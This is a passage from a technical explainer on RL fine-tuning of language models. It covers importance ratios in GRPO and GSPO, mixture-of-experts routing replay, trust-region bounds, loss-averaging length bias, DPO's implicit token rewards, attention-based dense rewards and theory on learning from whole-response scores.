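The approximation is good in the first row, poor in the second and useless in the third. Its quality depends on the total drift over the response, so longer responses require the two policies to be closer at each token. The approximation is less accurate for the gradient than for the objective. In the first row, the exact method multiplies each token's gradient by 1.105 and the token-level method by 1.0001, a difference of about 10%. The gradients match exactly only when the policies are identical.

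The earlier two-token example, in which only AA earns a reward of 1, shows what the approximation misses. Suppose the old policy chose A half the time at both positions and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.6. The true average reward is now 0.36. Weighting AA by its exact ratio, 1.44, gives 0.36, while the first-order ratio of 1.4 gives 0.35. Qi and colleagues derive an exact formula for this error, the average over old responses of:

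R · Σ_t (w_t − 1) · (w_{t+1} · … · w_T − 1)

Here it comes to 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01. The true gradient for the first-token logit of A is 0.144, and the token-level method gives 0.12. The method undervalues a first A because it still uses a probability of 0.5 that a second A will follow.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues split each token ratio into two factors, both of which must stay close to 1 for the approximation to hold. The first compares the sampling software with the training software at the same weights, and the second compares the current weights with the old ones.

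### Tests on a mixture-of-experts model

Both conditions are harder to meet in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and uses only a few for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the model selects, and the token's probability may then change sharply. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

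One remedy, Routing Replay, records the experts chosen under the old policy and reuses them when computing the ratios. The recorded choices can come from the training software or the sampling software, and using the sampling software's choices reduces both kinds of mismatch. Either way, the trainer optimizes a slightly different model from the one that will run afterward.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested these ideas on the same 30-billion-parameter model, using math problems with checkable answers and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They sampled at lower numerical precision than they trained to widen the gap between the two programs. Their basic method, MiniRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, multiplies each token's term by its ratio and sums the terms.

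With one update per batch, this basic method was the most stable and scored highest. Removing the ratios made training collapse quickly. The weights had not changed since sampling, so the software mismatch alone caused the collapse. Dividing each response's loss by its length left training stable but lowered the scores. Routing Replay did not help.

With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. Replaying the training software's routing choices worked better with two updates, while replaying the sampling software's choices worked better with four or eight. The researchers suggest that the distortion from replay outweighs its benefit when the old and current policies are close. Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores.

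Changes that keep the ratios near 1 helped, which fits the theory. But the team compared training curves and did not measure the gap between the two gradients. For a response of 32,768 tokens and a σ of 0.01, Cai and colleagues' formula gives the response ratio a variance of about 25, so the approximation would often be poor for the longest responses. The theory is better at predicting which changes help than at explaining why token-level training still works at such lengths.

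### GSPO's response ratio

Five months earlier, several of the same researchers had argued against token ratios altogether. Zheng, Liu and colleagues called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" and proposed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". GSPO gives each response a single ratio:

s = W^(1/T) = (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T)^(1/T)

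This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) points out that it equals the response's perplexity under the old policy divided by its perplexity under the current one. GSPO multiplies the gradient of every token in the response by s · A / T, whereas GRPO uses w_t · A / T.

GSPO's ratio s is the bandit's exact importance ratio raised to the power 1/T, so it does not apply the exact correction. If every token ratio is 1.01, s is also 1.01, while the exact ratio for 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Taking the root removes nearly all of the noise, but also nearly all of the correction. Zheng, Liu and colleagues take the root because without it, a few tokens could change the ratio sharply, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

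The root also makes clipping very sensitive to ε. GSPO lets s fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, while GRPO lets its token ratios fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.27. For a 1,000-token response, GSPO's range corresponds to an exact ratio between 0.74 and 1.49. For 10,000 tokens, it runs from 0.05 to 55, so the limit on the whole response loosens as the response gets longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a range on the wrong scale can ruin a run without any obvious error. If GSPO used GRPO's 0.2, for example, a 1,000-token response could become 10⁷⁹ times as likely before it was clipped.

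Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate from even one sample, and more samples only make it less noisy. So Zheng, Liu and colleagues' argument against token ratios, that importance sampling needs many samples from the same distribution and GRPO has only one token from each prefix, is weaker than the case for trying something else. A token ratio is wrong because it leaves out the other tokens' ratios. GSPO includes them, but it uses the geometric mean of all the ratios instead of their product.

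GSPO's reported results are still good. Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, after some initial fine-tuning, with four updates per batch and checkable rewards. GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO for the same compute and scored higher on competition math and programming tests. Unlike GRPO, it did not need Routing Replay to train properly. GSPO also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, because clipping a response removes all of its tokens. The team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

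*Rethinking GSPO* attributes this stability to averaging, which dampens the effect of a few tokens that switch experts. Averaging does dampen it, but a single token can still move s outside the clipping range. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 0.001 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then s is 0.993, a change of 0.7%, which is more than 20 times what GSPO allows. GSPO then discards the whole response if its advantage is negative.

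GSPO may help mostly by discarding responses through clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on math using GSPO's clipping, with and without the ratio as a weight. The two reward curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this result preliminary, but it is to be expected, since nearly every weight is within a fraction of a percent of 1.

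### Error bounds and other limits on updates

A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the old one that improving the approximate objective is sure to improve the true reward. Its size depends on how large the approximation error can be. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives the classical bound on this error as T(T − 1) · d, where T is the number of tokens in the response and d is the largest KL divergence between the old and current next-token distributions at any prefix. With 4,096 tokens and d at 0.0001, the bound is 1,677. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, a bound this large can't guarantee that the true reward improves.

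They derive tighter bounds. One grows as T^1.5 and gives 35 in the same example. Another grows in proportion to T and gives 8.2 if the KL divergence for the whole response is 0.01, or 4.1 with a different measure of distance. They call this the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but a bound of 4.1 still exceeds the whole range of the reward. If both divergences were ten times smaller, the bound of 8.2 would fall to 0.82.

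Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the gap between the token-level and whole-response gradients instead. Their bound is proportional to exp(D) − 1, where D is the sum of |log w_t| over all tokens. For the three rows of the table above, that factor is 0.105, 1.72 and about 21,000.

Li, Liu and colleagues discard a response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They argue that PPO's clipping cannot replace this filter, partly because it limits the ratio in only one direction. For example, a token might have a probability of 0.001 in the sampling software and 0.9 in the training software because different experts handled it. Its ratio is then 900, and if the response was wrong, PPO leaves the ratio unclipped and makes a very large update.

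In their tests on Qwen3-8B-Base with math problems, PPO's clipping made training less stable, while dropping responses kept it stable. The theory does not cover those runs, which used a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the divergence in their numerical example. They also acknowledge that the guarantee requires every reachable prefix to satisfy the threshold, in which case there would be nothing to drop. The rule removes long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit at random, it removes about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

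Qi and colleagues keep the token as the unit but object to using ratios to decide what to clip. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though the probability has risen by only about 1 percentage point. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, though the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), uses the change in probability instead. Its simplest version uses only the change for the sampled token.

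One stability test used 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, while MiniRL and methods without a trust region collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse. These updates came from wrong answers and reduced the probability of a token whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking them was enough to prevent collapse.

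Qi and colleagues attribute MiniRL's failure to its clipping rule, which compares the current policy with the old one as recomputed by the training software and so does not account for the software mismatch. DPPO also collapsed when they switched it to this comparison. The Qwen team had stable runs with MiniRL, but on a different model and with Routing Replay.

Unlike the other work in this section, Qi and colleagues also trained with a reward model for human preferences. DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO, and did so faster, on both Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The Qwen model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test that adjusts for response length, so it probably did not just learn to exploit the reward model.

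Li, Li and colleagues randomly accept each token with a probability proportional to its importance ratio. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, so the method gives them a weight of 1. Rejected tokens keep their usual ratio, which is the wrong weight because they no longer follow the old policy's distribution. The method is therefore biased, although the paper presents it as unbiased. Suppose the old policy picks A and B equally often and the current one picks A with probability 0.6. The method accepts every A and two-thirds of the Bs, so the average weights are 1 for A and 0.93 for B instead of the correct 1.2 and 0.8. The method improved scores on math and search tasks, but probably by reducing noise.

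**Averaging up to each token.** Cai and colleagues' method, TAPO, weights token t by the geometric mean of the ratios up to and including t. Averages over longer prefixes vary less, so the clipping range narrows from 0.2 at the first token to between 0.0003 and 0.0004 at the maximum length. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math and programming with checkable answers and eight updates per batch. The average scores over four tests each were:

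| Method | Ratio | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | Each token, limited by change in probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| TAPO | Geometric mean up to each token | 41.0 | 58.6 |

GSPO beats GRPO, but DPPO, which corrects each token, beats GSPO on math and ties with it on programming. A better rule for limiting updates seems to matter at least as much as whether the method corrects each token or the whole response. Differences of a few points are uncertain because Cai and colleagues ran the competing methods at their default settings and reported each method's best checkpoint.

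### Three ways to average the loss

After computing a term for each token, the trainer has to combine them. The policy gradient simply adds them up, in both formulations. Most code divides by something, and the choice of divisor changes how much each token counts. Take a group of two responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 900:

| Averaging | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response | Long response's share of the total weight |
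|---|---|---|---|
| Per response, as in GRPO | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% |
| Per token | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 90% |
| By a fixed length of 1,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 90% |

Dividing by a fixed length only rescales the gradient, which the learning rate can absorb. Per-token averaging weights all tokens in the group equally, but its divisor depends on the lengths of the responses the policy sampled. If both responses had 100 tokens, each token would have a weight of 1/200. When the trainer averages within each group, each token counts for less on prompts that draw long responses.

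Per-response averaging makes a larger change. It is equivalent to a bandit in which each response's advantage is divided by the response's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. Each token of a 100-token answer gets −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training pushes the policy away from the long wrong answer a tenth as hard, so it favors long wrong answers over short ones. For correct answers, the effect reverses and favors short ones. A discount factor below 1 produces the same pattern.

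Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. They also found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, some of which are older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by that length is harmless.

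### Evidence that responses get longer

Liu and colleagues argue that the loss caused part of the growth in response length during the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. In their runs on math problems, wrong answers grew progressively longer with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things at once. But the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group, so dividing by it cannot by itself favor long wrong answers over short ones.

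*RL in Name Only?* also reports that responses grow longer under GRPO, and calls the uniform spread of credit over all tokens the main cause. Uniform credit alone can't explain the growth, because it leaves the average gradient correct and adds no preference for length beyond what the reward contains. The bias comes from dividing by length, and elsewhere the paper does mention this division together with uniform credit.

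*R²PO* (2026) reports average answer lengths on 100 GSM8K problems at an early and a later stage of GRPO training. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. Liu and colleagues predict a change in this direction, but the increase is only 5%, and the average for wrong answers probably comes from few examples, since a model that does well on GSM8K gets few of 100 problems wrong.

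The effect seems to be larger when response lengths vary more within a group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared two small models under per-response averaging. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same prompt varied widely in length, trained unstably, and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. The other model, which had already learned to reason from a larger model, had more uniform lengths and trained stably.

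Responses can also grow without per-response averaging. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with a token-level loss. Its responses kept getting longer, even on simple questions that it answered correctly at the first attempt. According to the paper, this loss gives longer sequences more credit. A long response does have more total weight, but it has the same extra weight in the exact gradient, so that alone isn't a bias. The model may instead have learned on hard problems that longer reasoning increases reward, and then reasoned at length on easy ones too.

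The reward model is another source of long answers in RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models learned poorly from most human comparisons and that their most confident predictions, including wrong ones, tended to favor the longer response. A policy trained on such scores will write longer answers however the trainer averages the loss.

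## Per-token rewards from whole-response preferences

In RLHF, people compare complete responses and do not mark the tokens they like or dislike. Several methods try to recover a reward for each token from these comparisons. The best-known ones build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or newly sampled text.

### DPO as a bandit

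RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. When the action is the whole response, that policy has a formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-scoring responses and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. DPO avoids the problem by solving for the reward:

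r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

As in reward-model training, the difference between two responses' rewards gives the log odds of a preference (the Bradley–Terry model), and β · log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and minimizes this loss for each pair, where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log odds into a probability:

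−log σ( β · log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log ratio as the score.

### The same policy, token by token

Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss in the token-level MDP. Let V*(s) be the optimal value of prefix s, the highest expected reward from there on after subtracting the KL penalties still to come. It is zero once the response is finished. The optimal policy satisfies this equation at every token:

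β · log [ π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward, which equals the token's own reward plus the change in optimal value that the token causes. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, so the implicit rewards add up to R − V*(x), where R is the response's total reward. V*(x) is the same constant as β · log Z(x), and it cancels as before when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The code for DPO is therefore identical in the bandit and token-level views.

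Take the earlier example in which every response has two tokens, A or B, and only AA earns a reward of 1. Let the reference model choose A and B equally often, and let β be 1. The optimal value is the logarithm of an average over the reference model's next tokens. After a first A, it is log(0.5 · e¹ + 0.5 · e⁰) = 0.620. After a first B, it is 0. At the prompt, it is log(0.5 · e^0.620 + 0.5 · e⁰) = 0.357. The implicit rewards follow by subtraction:

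| Response | Reward | Implicit reward, token 1 | Implicit reward, token 2 | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.475 |
| AB | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | 0.175 |
| BA | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | 0.175 |
| BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | 0.175 |

The optimal policy picks A first with probability 0.5 · e^0.263 = 0.650 and then A again with probability 0.5 · e^0.380 = 0.731, which gives AA a probability of 0.475. The bandit formula gives 0.25e / (0.25e + 0.75), which is also 0.475. Adding 0.357 to the sum of the two implicit rewards in any row gives the response's reward.

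### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

The implicit rewards are only one way to split a response's reward among its tokens. Take any function Φ of the prefix that is zero for finished responses, and change each token's reward to:

r'_t = r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

This change, called potential-based reward shaping, shifts the total reward for every response to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(x), so the optimal policy and all preference probabilities stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's log ratios can represent any token reward function up to shaping.

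For text, any two splits with the same total for every response differ only by shaping. This is because only one path leads to each prefix, so Φ can store whatever difference between the splits has built up along that path. In the example, one split gives 1 for the second A in AA. Another gives 1 for a first A and −1 for a B after it. Both give every response the same total, so a trainer couldn't determine which split is right from any number of comparisons between complete responses.

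DPO produces one split of the reward among tokens, and that split depends on the reference model. Suppose that after a first A the reference model writes a second A 99% of the time instead of half the time. The implicit rewards for AA change from 0.263 and 0.380 to 0.378 and 0.006. People's preferences haven't changed, but the first token now gets nearly all the credit because the second was almost certain to follow. An implicit reward measures how much a token changes the prospects of the response, so it may not identify the token that caused a person's preference. If a reader rejects a summary for a wrong figure in its last line, and an earlier phrase made that figure nearly inevitable, DPO assigns most of the penalty to the earlier phrase.

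The sign of an implicit reward can also mislead. The average implicit reward over tokens sampled from the reference model equals −β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so the average is never positive. In the example, 0.263 and −0.357 average −0.047. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Trainers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, so the responses' implicit rewards have to fall on average.

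The evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38K to 250K and "entry level" to "management". The trained model gave the altered words lower rewards and kept the rewards for the other tokens about the same. This is encouraging, but the planted errors were obvious. Real preferences often depend on tone or completeness, which can't be traced to a single word.

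*Se-DPO* (2026) measured how stable these rewards are. During DPO training, the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved steadily toward the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. In a separate run that learned a credit weight for each token, the early and final top 20% shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance. A trainer who took token weights from an early checkpoint would mostly emphasize different tokens than one who used the final checkpoint.

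### Training PPO on DPO's token rewards

*DPO Meets PPO* puts implicit rewards to work in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It first trains a DPO model, π_dpo, on the preference data. PPO then trains a fresh copy of the starting model with this reward at each token:

β₁ · log [ π_dpo(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] − β₂ · log [ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

The first term is DPO's implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from a small conventional reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

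*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains similar token rewards from labels on single responses, raises the question of what these rewards can add when teacher and student start from the same model and use the same data. Without the extra score, the best policy depends on β₁ and β₂. If they are equal, the two terms combine into −β · log [ π / π_dpo ], and the best policy is the DPO model itself. If β₁ is larger, the best policy exaggerates DPO's changes to the reference model. Any other improvement has to come from the conventional reward model or from the way PPO learns on newly sampled text.

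The experiments used Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback on model outputs. The scores below are win rates judged by a language model, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is another method that trains directly on preference pairs.

| Method | Where the learned reward goes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No PPO stage | 17.4 | 13.2 |
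| SimPO | No PPO stage | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | Last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, grouped | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, delayed | Last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| PPO with DPO shaping | Every token, but totals match the reward model | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In all three RTO rows, each response gets the same total reward, and only the timing of the reward differs. With γ = 1 and exact values, the three would have the same average gradient, so the 6 to 7 point lead of per-token rewards must come from noise or from the critic's errors.

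The last row helps explain how. It adds DPO's implicit reward at each token and subtracts the sum at the end, so a response's total is just the conventional reward model's score. This is shaping, with Φ(s) equal to β₁ times the log ratios added up so far. Shaping enters PPO's advantages in the same way as a change to the critic:

r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) = r_t + [V̂ + Φ](s_{t+1}) − [V̂ + Φ](s_t)

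PPO therefore behaves as if its critic had predicted V̂ + Φ. If the DPO model were optimal for a terminal reward, its log ratios up to prefix s would add up to V*(s) − V*(x), the change in optimal value since the prompt. The DPO model thus gives the critic an initial estimate, and the critic only has to learn to correct the errors in Φ. This shaped version did about as well as full RTO, and the paper likewise concludes that most of the benefit comes from shaping rather than from a better total reward.

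RTO's success is therefore stronger evidence that its prefix values are good than that its rewards identify the tokens people prefer. The comparison with plain PPO is also less controlled than the comparison among the RTO rows, because plain PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model while RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one alongside its DPO model. In a separate test of dataset size, RTO matched PPO's result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, whereas PPO leveled off early.

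### Spreading the score by attention

A reward model's attention layers already compute how much each token of a response contributes to the representation from which the model predicts the score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score among the tokens. They take the last layer's attention, average it over the layer's parallel heads and rescale it to add up to 1 over the response. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the score. A setting between 0 and 1 controls what fraction of the score they spread this way, and the rest stays at the last token. The method requires almost no extra computation, but the policy and the reward model must split text into tokens in the same way.

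They compared it with ordinary PPO, which puts the whole score at the end, and with an even spread over all tokens. The average rewards during training, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Task | Policy | Attention | Last token | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, 6B | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
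| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Distributing the reward by attention clearly helped on movie reviews, where it reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. The difference on summaries could be due to chance. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly achieved about 86% of the gain without using any information about which tokens matter. A language model judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one 69.3% of the time, but Chan and colleagues did not report this test for the evenly spread reward.

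Spreading the reward evenly across tokens can help because it shortens the delay before a reward, so the advantages of early tokens depend less on the critic when λ is below 1. This fits another of their experiments, which varied the length of the movie reviews. Ordinary PPO became unstable as reviews grew to 140–160 tokens, and many runs collapsed after finding a good policy, while every method with per-token rewards stayed stable. They did not search widely for better PPO settings, so a different λ might have kept some of those runs stable.

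Chan and colleagues also argue that their method is a form of reward shaping and so cannot change the best policy. Their proof treats the finished response as fixed, but a later token can change both the score and the attention on earlier tokens. Suppose two responses share their first token. One scores 1 with 90% of the attention on that token, and the other scores 0.9 with 10% on it. If the method spreads the whole score across the tokens by attention, the second token receives 0.1 in the better response and 0.81 in the worse one. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token on, so it would learn the worse ending. Leaving half the score at the end does not fix this, because the second token's returns are then 0.55 and 0.855. DPO's implicit rewards avoid the problem because each depends only on the token and the text before it.

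Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign. If a good answer contains one false sentence, that sentence's tokens get positive rewards too. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) first gives each sentence a reward, then divides it among the sentence's tokens in positive shares, so tokens in the same sentence still share a sign. It applies the shares by rescaling PPO's advantages token by token, with extra clipping for stability. Unlike shaping, this rescaling changes the average gradient, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

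### A theorem in favor of token rewards

*DPO Meets PPO* also makes a theoretical case for the token-level MDP. Its main comparison assumes that a strong language model judges the responses and that each token's reward is the log-probability this judge assigns to it. It also assumes that there are A possible tokens, that every response is H tokens long, and that the judge gives at least one response a probability of A^(−ξ) or more.

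With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that receives only each response's total reward may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. If it receives a reward for every token, it needs to try at most A^(ξ+1) responses, because it can rule out every response that begins with a prefix whose probability has dropped below A^(−ξ). For A = 2, H = 20 and ξ = 4, these numbers are 1,048,576 and 32.

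The theorem is correct, but it compares two kinds of feedback, not the bandit and MDP formulations. Its faster learner receives a true reward for each token, which people in RLHF do not provide. A token-level MDP with only a terminal reward corresponds to the theorem's slower learner. Dividing a learned response score among the tokens may help the optimizer, but it adds no new human judgments.

Even the smaller number is enormous for real text. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the best 100-token response has an average probability of one half per token, ξ is about 6.4 and the bound is about 10³⁵ responses. Neither number reflects a network's ability to generalize from one text to another.

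A second theorem in the paper does start from preferences between whole responses. It assumes that token rewards are a linear function of known features and shows that a cautious version of RTO finds a nearly optimal policy if the data cover the right responses. The error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the product of the response length and the largest possible token reward. For 100 tokens with rewards of up to 0.1 each, that factor is about 22,000. Such factors are common in learning from comparisons because people nearly always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices no longer show how much better it is.

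### How much harder one score per response makes learning

Theorists working outside language models have studied whether learning from a single score takes much more data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) consider a learner that observes only the sum of rewards over an episode. The learner estimates the reward of each step by least squares, choosing step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals.

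Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this approach can work nearly as well as seeing the step rewards. Their setting is offline, meaning that the learner has a fixed dataset of past episodes. The error in estimating a policy's total reward is at most proportional to:

H^1.5 · √( C · log(number of candidate reward functions) / n )

Here n is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy of interest reaches the state and takes the action to how often the policy that produced the data does. Algorithms given the reward for every step also need data in proportion to C, so having only totals multiplies the data needed by at most a power of H. Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences and to DPO.

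C can be very large for text. Only one path leads to each prefix, so covering the states means covering whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, C is about 14,000. The paper's comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but a C this large makes both guarantees weak.

Using the advantages of any policy as per-token rewards preserves the best policy, because over an episode they add up to the total reward minus a constant. Using the expected final reward after each token can change which policy is best. Suppose the response AA has reward 1, AB has reward 0, and both responses that start with B have reward 0.9. Under a policy that picks letters at random, the expected reward is 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. If the learner receives these expected rewards at each token, AA totals 1.5 and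 BA totals 1.8, so it learns to start with B. With advantages, the totals are 0.3 and 0.2, so it learns AA. This supports methods such as VinePPO that use changes in value. DPO's implicit rewards are also advantages, specifically those of the optimal policy.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many episodes are needed to learn from total rewards. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² when step rewards are observed. The extra factor of H arises even in a simple chain with two actions and known transitions, so it comes only from compressing H rewards into one number. Learning from preferences between episodes has the same leading dependence on H, multiplied by constants from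 the preference model.

That result assumes that an episode's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that if an episode of H steps succeeds only when every step does, a learner may need about 2ᴴ episodes, or roughly a billion for 30 steps. Nearly every episode in their hard case fails, and the learner can tell almost nothing from a failure about where it went wrong. A long proof has a similar structure, since one false step can ruin it. But a pretrained model that already solves a problem some of the time is far from this worst case.

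Splitting up the feedback helps more with yes-or-no labels than with summed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into m segments and gives feedback on each. If the feedback is the sum of rewards in a segment, more segments hardly speed up learning. If it is a yes-or-no label, the bounds depend on exp(H · r_max / (2m)), where H is the number of steps in an episode and r_max is the largest reward for one step. For 100 steps and an r_max of 0.1, this factor is about 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each paragraph could therefore be much more useful than one on the whole answer, though the theorem concerns simpler problems than writing.

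Those extra labels would add new information, which redistributing a score does not. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on labels for each step of a math solution with ones trained on outcomes. A larger reward model supplied the step labels. The step-trained models were better at choosing a correct answer from 500 attempts at every amount of data tested. The comparison covered only selection among finished solutions, not policy training.

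### Why learning needs structure

One score per response can be a much larger handicap when the learner also chooses what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps and known transitions in which learning from outcomes needs exponentially many samples in d, the number of reward parameters. With step rewards, about d²/ε² samples are enough. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes or preferences when a modest range of data can cover every policy under consideration. Text generation with unrestricted policies is far from meeting this condition, because covering every policy means covering every response.

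*Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem that combines the two formulations. The learner picks tokens one at a time and cannot take them back, but sees only a noisy score for the finished text. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always giving the best response. For a fixed prompt, a vocabulary of n tokens, a maximum length L and T rounds, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of the smaller of √(nᴸ · T) and T. Because nᴸ is far larger than any feasible number of rounds, the learner makes essentially no progress in the worst case. Choosing token by token does not help if the score of one text cannot be used to predict the score of any other.

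They then assume that appending the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their scores. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, regret grows roughly as L · n · T^(2/3) for a fixed prompt, and choosing the token that looks best at each step is nearly optimal.

The assumption is strong, and it fails in the two-token example. Under a random policy, A and B are worth 0.5 and 0, but adding A to both widens the gap, since AA and BA are worth 1 and 0. It also fails in ordinary language. For example, "these mushrooms are" and "these mushrooms aren't" are about equally useful, but adding "poisonous" to both makes their usefulness differ. Shin and colleagues tested the assumption with Llama 3 on two datasets, one of them human preference data, and found that texts grew closer on average as they shared more final tokens. However, they measured distances between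 the model's internal representations, not differences in how people rated the texts.

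## Is RLHF barely reinforcement learning?

In RLHF, a language model gets one score for a finished text, and its answer has no effect on the next prompt. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued that this is barely reinforcement learning. Others have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Most of these arguments have little to do with whether an action is a token or a whole response.

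### Karpathy's comparison with AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned from winning and losing games until it could beat the best human players. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines training it with RLHF instead. People would say which of two board positions they preferred, a judgment Karpathy calls a "vibe check". A trainer would fit a reward model to perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and AlphaGo would then learn to play moves that lead to high-scoring positions.

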